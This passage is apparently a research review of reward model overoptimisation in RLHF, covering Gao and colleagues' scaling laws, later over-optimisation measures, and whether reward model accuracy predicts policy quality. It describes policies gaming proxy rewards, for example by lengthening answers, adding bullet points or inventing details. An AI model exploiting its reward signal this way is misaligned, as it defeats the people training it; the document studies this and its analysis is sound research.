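Votes are too expensive for an experiment that needs hundreds of measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model, in a design that many later researchers have copied:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, provides the gold reward.
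2. A policy writes pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold reward becomes the chosen one. This produced 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which the researchers held out for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. Their scores are the proxy reward.
4. The researchers optimise a policy for the proxy reward, using best-of-N or PPO.
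5. They plot the policy's average gold reward against its KL divergence from the starting policy.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward first rose and then fell while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting policy's average gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

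$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

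With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-N curve looks like this:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve would fall back to zero at a divergence of 16 nats, or about 24 million responses per prompt. An experiment with N = 16 responses per prompt would show only the rising part, so researchers might conclude that the reward model was safe to optimise.

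Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it probably fails for very small changes.

Larger proxies did better. As they grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, while $\alpha$ stayed almost constant for reinforcement learning. More training data also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, whereas going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not help.

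Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters affected over-optimisation less than the researchers had expected. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. They warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

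Later researchers have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N. The general shape of the curve therefore has better support than the logarithm in the formula.

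Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of $K$, the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

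$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Optimising further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and more data helps only if $K$ is large enough. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the highest possible gain by about 25%. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. The predicted gain levels off and never falls, so the formula can be used to estimate how much improvement the data can support, but not how much damage further optimisation would do.

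### Later measures of over-optimisation

A plotted curve is hard to compare across many reward models, so Kim and colleagues reduce it to one number. They fit curves of the best-of-N form for the gold reward, $f$, and for the proxy, $g$, and compute

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ marks the strongest optimisation tested, here N = 1,024 or about 5.9 nats. If the area between the curves is 0.5 and the area under the gold curve is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.25. Zero would mean that the curves coincide.

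$\gamma$ was computed in two ways, once with an existing reward model as the gold standard and once with the share of maths problems answered correctly. The second method needs no gold model because answers can be checked against an answer key. Reward models with low $\gamma$ generally led to better results with both best-of-64 and PPO. The PPO result is more informative, because $\gamma$ is itself calculated from best-of-N on some of the same problems, which partly explains its agreement with the best-of-64 results.

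Because measuring $\gamma$ takes a lot of compute, Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it with less. They tried 16 designs and used $r^2$, the square of Pearson's coefficient, to measure how well each one predicted $\gamma$. For one policy, a design like RewardBench's maths section, with human solutions as the chosen responses and GPT-4's errors as the rejected ones, had an $r^2$ of 0.03. A design with three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models reached 0.94. But the designs that predicted $\gamma$ best were not the best at predicting PPO results, so they recommend using $\gamma$ as a check on a benchmark and not as its target.

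Averages can hide the scores that matter most to a policy, which are the highest ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compare the whole distribution of proxy rewards with that of gold rewards. After standardising the scores, they use the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

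where $a$ and $a'$ are random proxy scores, $b$ and $b'$ are random gold scores, and $k$ is a function that is large when two scores are close. If the proxy scores resemble each other more than they resemble the gold scores, the discrepancy is large. It would be zero for a proxy that gave the right spread of scores to the wrong responses, so it complements the usual curves but can't replace them.

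Wolf and colleagues used it to study iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. They ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together from round to round. But the averages did not show that within every round, the gap between them grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

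In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but in later rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The most reliable method was to train each reward model on all the data collected so far and restart the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, so a good new reward model could be rated poorly because the policy had over-optimised an earlier one.

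Wang and colleagues measure how much of the gain in proxy reward is real. After putting both rewards on a common scale, they define the capture index as

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

If proxy reward rises by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means gold reward has fallen. The index is unstable when the proxy gain is small, so it isn't computed for gains below 0.25 standard deviations.

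For best-of-N, the researchers drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At N = 64, the average index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which the researchers attribute to their KL penalty. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the two results are compatible.

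### From human votes to exam scores

Measures of the final policy's quality vary as much as optimisation methods. Frick and colleagues used votes. Kim and colleagues used exam accuracy for maths, unit tests for code, and a language model to judge whether a response refused a request. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports both gold reward and the share of problems solved. A reward model can do well on one of these measures for reasons that are irrelevant to another. For example, exam accuracy doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear.

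Counselling has neither an answer key nor a large pool of voters. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from real and simulated therapy cases, with the counsellor's original reply as the preferred response, and compares the benchmark's results with those of best-of-N sampling. When such a reference reply exists, researchers can also compute BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words in two texts. BERTScore needs little compute, but it can give a low score to a good reply that takes a different approach from the reference.

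Two measures of the same policy's quality can give different results. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues checked a random 2% of training responses by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward, and heavily penalised those whose proxy reward had been too high. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20, which suggests a large improvement. Because the gold reward was now part of the training, they also had two language models compare the policy's answers with the starting policy's. The policy trained with the checks won 67.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 66.6% without them.

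### What a gold reward model cannot reveal

A gold reward model is in some ways easier to work with than human annotators, who often disagree. In Gao and colleagues' main design, its labels are always consistent. Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels and found that their formula still held, but people's mistakes are not purely random. Many people may make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one.

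The gold model may also share errors with the proxies, since all of them are language models trained in similar ways. Any error they share will look like real quality. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models to reduce this risk, but both come from the Skywork V2 series, which Luo and colleagues had criticised partly for scoring shorter answers higher. Language models from another family also compared pairs of responses and agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of them. This agreement makes large errors in the gold reward less likely, though the judges could share some of them.

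Average gold reward on ordinary prompts can miss serious faults. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained with the Qwen-based reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained with the Llama-based model did so much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The training and evaluation prompts rarely included such questions, so the researchers found these faults only by testing for them separately.

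Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the one between the gold model and what people actually want. One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the second gap. With N = 10, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is the usual answer and had a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 30,000, it scored a response about potholes that let water damage passing vehicles highest, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

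## Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Accuracy predicts the quality of the policy fairly well under best-of-N sampling and less reliably under reinforcement learning. In both cases, it is more useful for identifying bad reward models than for choosing between good ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that three papers had already reported that more accurate reward models don't always lead to stronger policies. The experiments on this question differ a lot in design, and some of the most striking numbers depend on one or two reward models.

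### Ten reward models with known amounts of error

A controlled test needs reward models that differ in little besides accuracy. Wen and colleagues made ten by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten copies of a dataset of about 112,000 preference pairs they had collected. To add labeling errors, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs in each copy. If 10% of the labels are wrong in one copy and 15% in another, the two copies disagree on 5% of the pairs.

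Each of the ten reward models served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. The researchers measured accuracy as how often the proxy agreed with the gold reward on RewardBench's pairs. For each combination, they also computed the normalised drop ratio, the share of the gold reward's gain that the proxy achieves. They computed this ratio for both best-of-N sampling at N = 1,280 and PPO, using RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts.

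| Relation between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson's coefficient | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The mean reciprocal rank measures how well accuracy identifies the proxy that produces the best policy. The score is 1 if the most accurate proxy produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second-best, and so on. Choosing by accuracy is much better than picking one of the nine proxies at random, which would score 0.31 on average, but it often misses the best proxy. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy also led to quite different policies.

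Wen and colleagues think accuracy predicts PPO results less well because PPO is less stable and changes the policy more. When they repeated the experiment with the same reward models and again no KL penalty, Spearman's coefficient for PPO was 0.484 instead of 0.610, which supports the point about stability. With a KL penalty of 0.05, it rose to 0.669, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.396, so accuracy predicted the overall ranking better and the best policy less well. Since the coefficients from the two sets of runs without a penalty differ by 0.13, part of the penalty's apparent effect may be chance.

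All 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 90 separate experiments would. Random label errors are also less systematic than the weaknesses of real reward models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with existing open reward models. They used each model for best-of-32 selection and had GPT-4o grade the selected responses. Higher RewardBench scores again went with better responses, but response quality still varied among reward models with similar scores.

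### Which test data predict best

The correlation also depends on which prompts are in the test. Under best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.610 with policy quality on maths, while accuracy on easy chat prompts had only 0.288. Testing on the subject of interest therefore helped under best-of-N, but it did not help reliably under PPO, where the correlation for maths prompts was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one subject changes its answers in another.

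Testing a reward model on responses from the policy it will train made little difference in these experiments. With responses from the Llama policy, Spearman's coefficient was 0.644 for best-of-N and 0.648 for PPO, compared with 0.753 and 0.610 for RewardBench's original responses, which come from many models.

The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the results of PPO when the chosen response was among the best available and the rejected one was middling. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. The researchers argue that PPO pushes the policy further towards responses with a high gold reward than best-of-N does, so mistakes among good responses do more harm in PPO.

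Using more responses per prompt also made accuracy slightly better at predicting policy quality. Going from two to five raised the coefficient from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. But people have to make more comparisons to rank five responses than to rank two. With the number of comparisons fixed, the benefit for best-of-N shrank quickly as responses were added, and there was no significant benefit for PPO.

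Frick and colleagues compared many more measures, using the nine DPO-trained policies they had put on Chatbot Arena. The best single predictor of a policy's Arena score was the reward model's accuracy on individual human votes, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. How accurately the reward model ranked 20 language models predicted almost nothing about the policy's score, even though each ranking combines thousands of judgements. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking, but DPO learns from one pair at a time, so those errors still give it wrong labels.

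Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the votes less well. The published scores give a Pearson correlation of about 0.60 between Arena score and average accuracy on the five correctness benchmarks, and about 0.75 for maths alone. The 0.60 depends heavily on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, which had both the highest accuracy and the best policy. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. One advantage of the correctness measures is that their correlations stayed the same when the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, while those of the human-vote measures fell slightly.

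Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the differences between the models' scores were small and a poor indicator of quality. The negative correlation is therefore not a reason for a developer to look for a low score.

A reward model's weakest area may predict the quality of the policy better than its average does. The researchers put the scores for different kinds of prompt, such as coding and instruction following, on a common scale. When they predicted the Arena score from each reward model's lower scores instead of its mean, the correlation for accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area during training. With nine reward models, though, the increase is too small to count as evidence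 by itself.

These results all come from one starting policy and one training method, and four trained policies performed slightly worse than the starting one.

### The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues made the largest comparison. They scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each one to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering maths, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the selected responses. Factuality was the most predictive of the six domains. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests the skills they measure.

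The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The researchers also tried stronger models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy with a lot of room for improvement.

They then trained the same policy with PPO, using each of 17 reward models. Twelve of these started from a Tulu model, as the policy did, and were trained on preference data whose prompts resembled those used in PPO. The researchers made three of the twelve bad on purpose by training them on reversed preferences. Of the other five, three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two were trained only on Skywork's preference data. The table shows eight of the 17. The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so their scores can be compared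 only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same origin, high learning rate, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same origin, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same origin, reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same origin, reversed preferences | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
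| Same origin, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama base, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Training with the nine good reward models of the same origin raised that to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine. So a RewardBench 2 score of 20 was a clear warning, but differences between 50 and 68 did not predict how well the policy would score after PPO.

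The Llama-based reward model in the table has the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17 reward models and was the best at picking from 16 responses, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points when used as the reward for PPO. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. The three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness test, so using one of those benchmarks instead would not have predicted the small improvement.

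A single correlation coefficient does not show this pattern. Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, but it is about −0.72 without the three that learned reversed preferences. For the same 14 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is still positive, at about 0.66.

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model related to their own policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. The observation behind this advice is clear, but it comes from five reward models and one policy. The researchers also report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. A careful developer would use that checkpoint too, but reporting it hides any later decline. The nine good reward models might have looked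 less alike if training had continued for a fixed time.

### Moderate accuracy and larger reward models

An earlier experiment suggested that a reward model can be too accurate. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score long answers to factual questions for relevance, factual correctness and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by changing the number of training steps. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and scored the results with three separate reward models.

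| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used for grading |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factual correctness | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and argue that moderately accurate reward models give feedback better suited to the task. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which is consistent with later theory about reward variance.

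The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The graders were hardly more accurate than the best reward models and were wrong in 22% to 30% of cases, so they could easily misjudge small differences between policies. The researchers also looked for the best result over many combinations of reward model and training length. If several combinations are about equally good, chance decides which comes first, and the winner is more likely to fall in the middle of the range because there are more combinations there than at the top. They acknowledge that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and that larger policies might behave differently.

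A more recent experiment points the other way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, compares reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which another language model judges answers to difficult prompts. It also scored about 3 points higher on a maths competition than the policy trained with the smallest reward model. Coding results differed by less than 1 point.

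RewardBench scores generally rose with the quality of the reward model, but a higher score didn't always mean a better policy. The researchers suspect this is because most scores were already above 90, where small differences no longer matter, and because resistance to exploitation matters more. For example, the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard result was much worse after an adjustment for style. Response lengths stayed far more stable with the largest reward model.

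Training settings account for some of the difference between reward models. In early runs with the smallest reward model, training collapsed soon after step 350. The researchers then changed how they averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards, which kept training stable until step 950 and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. The same changes did not help with the largest reward model. Training without them therefore favours the larger model, and tuning the settings for each one might narrow the gap.

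RLHF can improve a policy on one benchmark and make it worse on another. Training with the largest reward model raised one 8-billion-parameter policy's ArenaHard score by 18.2 points, to 89.9, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of obeying exact instructions, by 20.8 points, to 45.5. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, one reason is that the reward model gives high scores to qualities people like even when they conflict with strict constraints. An evaluator therefore has to specify which benchmark counts before testing whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's quality.

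Together, these experiments don't support aiming for a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues increased accuracy by training the same small network for longer, which can lead to overfitting, while NVIDIA used larger networks. Reward models that reach the same accuracy in these two ways can still behave differently when a policy optimises for them.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

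A generative reward model outputs an explanation with its verdict, so an evaluator can check both. *R-Align* gives an example in which someone writes that their presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but only because the kind reply uses bullet points. An accuracy test would mark this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points rather than respond kindly.

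To detect these cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison. Where several people had already commented on the responses, it combined their comments. Gemini then identified the points that decided the comparison and checked whether the reward model's explanation mentioned them. If $a$ is the reward model's accuracy and $s$ is the share of its correct verdicts that have the wrong reasons, the stricter score is

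$$F=a\,(1-s).$$

RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, and Qwen3-14B, whose policy did not, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). But RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. If only verdicts that were correct for the right reasons are counted, their scores fall to 30.6% and 44.5%.

The researchers also trained new reward models in two ways. One rewarded every correct verdict, and the other rewarded a correct verdict only if its reasons were sound. They then used each reward model to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

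| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Stricter score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

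With RRM-32B included, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's average, compared with 0.95 for the stricter score. The results were similar on RewardBench 2 (0.38 and 0.92) and PPE's human votes (0.22 and 0.96).

These coefficients come from seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast between accuracy and the stricter score. For the six models in the table, the published scores on HelpSteer3 give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. On the other two test sets, the correlation is about 0.65 for accuracy on both, and 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score is still the better predictor, but accuracy now appears to have some predictive value too.

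Only the stricter score gave warning of RRM-32B's collapse, the kind of failure a developer would want to foresee. One case isn't enough to tell how often the score would warn of such collapses. Two of the seven reward models were also trained on a reward that closely resembles the stricter score, so the test partly shows that this training works. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison with reward models it had not trained for the purpose.

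Checking reasons also has practical limits. It needs a strong language model to write and compare the explanations, and two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. It also can't be used on scalar reward models, which output only a score.

### Matching the test to the goal

*Personalized RewardBench* defines the preference the same way in the test and in the final evaluation. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points the particular user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that covers these points and a rejected response that avoids them. Human annotators gave the chosen responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

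The highest-scoring reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best subject area. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had led RewardBench 2, scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. Most of the reward models weren't given the user's history, so they could identify the chosen response only when the user's wishes overlapped with what people generally want, or when that response was slightly better overall. Annotators rated the chosen responses 4.9 or higher for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

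The researchers report that accuracy on this benchmark correlates more strongly with the results of best-of-N and PPO than accuracy on earlier benchmarks for personal preferences does. Some of this advantage is built in, because the benchmark and the evaluation of the policy's answers both use the users' lists of points. That overlap is a strength for a developer who wants personalised answers, but the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark would predict performance on maths or safety.

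### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

Accuracy gives one number for a reward model, whatever the strength of the optimisation. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (October 2026) proposed predicting a curve instead. Their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), needs a set of texts, each rated by at least two people and scored by the proxy (here, the reward model). It estimates how much the average human rating would rise if texts with high proxy scores became more common.

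Let $D$ be the KL divergence from the original mix of texts. For small $D$, the predicted gain in human rating is

$$A\sqrt{D}+B\,D.$$

To define the coefficients, let $J$ be a text's human rating minus the average rating, and let $Z$ be its proxy score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$A=\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}[JZ],\qquad B=\mathbb{E}[JZ^2]-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3].$$

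$A$ is the correlation between ratings and proxy scores, multiplied by $\sqrt2$ and by the spread of the ratings. $B$ describes how the gain curves as optimisation gets stronger. It tends to be negative when texts with extreme proxy scores have lower ratings than a linear relation would give. The last term of $B$ corrects for skew in the proxy scores.

Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, so $A\approx0.71$. If $B=-0.5$, the predicted gain at $D=0.10$ is $0.22-0.05=0.17$. A second proxy with the same correlation but $B=0$ would give 0.22, so it is the better one to optimise, even though correlation alone would not distinguish the two. The curve has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N results, but PACE estimates the coefficients before any optimisation.

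Choi and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the texts, predicted the curve for the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In most of these tests, the proxy was one human rater and the target was the average of the others. In another, the proxy was GPT-4o. Predictions using both $A$ and $B$ had smaller errors than predictions using only $A$ or only the consistency of the ratings.

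PACE works only for very gentle optimisation. The researchers checked it up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 sampling can move a policy by 0.19 nats. Most of the tests also only reweighted existing texts, whereas a policy in training writes new ones. In the one experiment with real training, three DPO runs achieved about half the gain that the idealised calculation gives for the same divergence, and a reward model, rather than people, graded them. The method could help a developer decide whether a small step is worthwhile, but it can't predict over-optimisation.

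### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

The table sets out the experiments that relate accuracy to the resulting policy.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Judge of the policy | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with swapped labels | best-of-1,280 | another reward model | Spearman 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | the same 10 | PPO | another reward model | Spearman 0.61, or 0.48 in a repeat |
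| Frick and colleagues | 9 popular models | DPO | human votes | Pearson 0.77 for accuracy on votes, negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | seven benchmarks | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | nine benchmarks | flat for good models of the same origin, worse for other origins |
| Chen and colleagues | small models trained for different times | PPO | three reward models | best policy at moderate accuracy |
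| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 7 to 72 billion parameters | GRPO | ArenaHard, maths and code | positive overall, with exceptions |
| *R-Align* | 7 generative models | reinforcement learning | eight benchmarks | Pearson 0.22 to 0.38, or 0.65 to 0.81 without one model |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | scalar and generative | best-of-N and PPO | lists of users' wishes | stronger than for earlier personal benchmarks |

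The studies agree most clearly that accuracy predicts policy quality better for best-of-N than for PPO. Both studies that report coefficients for best-of-N and also ran PPO on some of the same reward models found this. It makes sense because best-of-N, much like an accuracy test, uses a reward model to compare finished responses from a fixed policy. The studies also agree that very inaccurate reward models produce poor policies, and several found that accuracy does little to predict policy quality among reward models that are already good.

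Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether the reward model and the policy should share an origin. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models with a different origin from the policy did badly. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is unrelated to the Llama policy, raised the policy's Arena score by 26 points, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by 2. The effect may be specific to PPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses during training, or to the particular reward models. Training the same policy with both algorithms on the same set of related and unrelated reward models would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

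The results on size conflict as well. The largest reward model was the best in NVIDIA's experiment, but the 340-billion-parameter model came last of nine on Chatbot Arena. NVIDIA's researchers trained their reward models as a series, whereas the nine on Chatbot Arena came from different developers who used different data. Size seems to help when the models are otherwise trained the same way, but other differences in training can easily outweigh it.

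The negative correlation for RewardBench does not necessarily contradict the positive ones that Wen and colleagues found with the same benchmark. Their labels came from the gold reward model that also judged the policy, so accuracy and policy quality were measured against the same preferences. On Chatbot Arena, voters judged the policies, and RewardBench's labels mostly don't represent their preferences. Accuracy on the voters' choices did predict the outcome there, just as accuracy on maths predicted best-of-N results on maths.

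## Why can equally accurate reward models train different policies?

Training depends on which responses a reward model misjudges, how often the policy would write those responses, and how far apart the model's scores are, but accuracy measures none of these.

### Rare errors that become common

Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues (2024) state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Wen and colleagues build on this theoretical paper.

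The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how equally accurate reward models can train different policies. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses has a serious flaw, and the reward model wrongly gives these responses a score of 10. It scores all the others between 0 and 1 and ranks them correctly. In a test on random pairs of the starting policy's responses, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so the reward model is about 99.8% accurate.

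The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=1$, the flawed responses get a total weight of $0.001\times e^{10}\approx 22$, and all the others together get at most $0.999\times e\approx 2.7$, so the policy produces flawed responses at least 89% of the time. With $\beta=2$, it produces them only 8% to 13% of the time.

Another reward model might make an equally rare mistake in the opposite direction, giving the lowest score to one excellent response in a thousand. It would also be 99.8% accurate, but the only harm from training on it would be that the policy stopped writing a response it already rarely wrote.

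*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that the risk from reward model errors depends on more than how far a policy moves from its starting point. A policy can move far in directions where the scores stay accurate, or move slightly and reach a region where they are wrong.

### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best responses do the most damage. They express the gold reward as a percentile, so that a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of the starting policy's responses. They also assume that the proxy puts responses in a different order but gives out the same set of scores. Let $q(u)$ be the true percentile of the response that the proxy places at percentile $u$. The best policy for the proxy then has an average gold reward of

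$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

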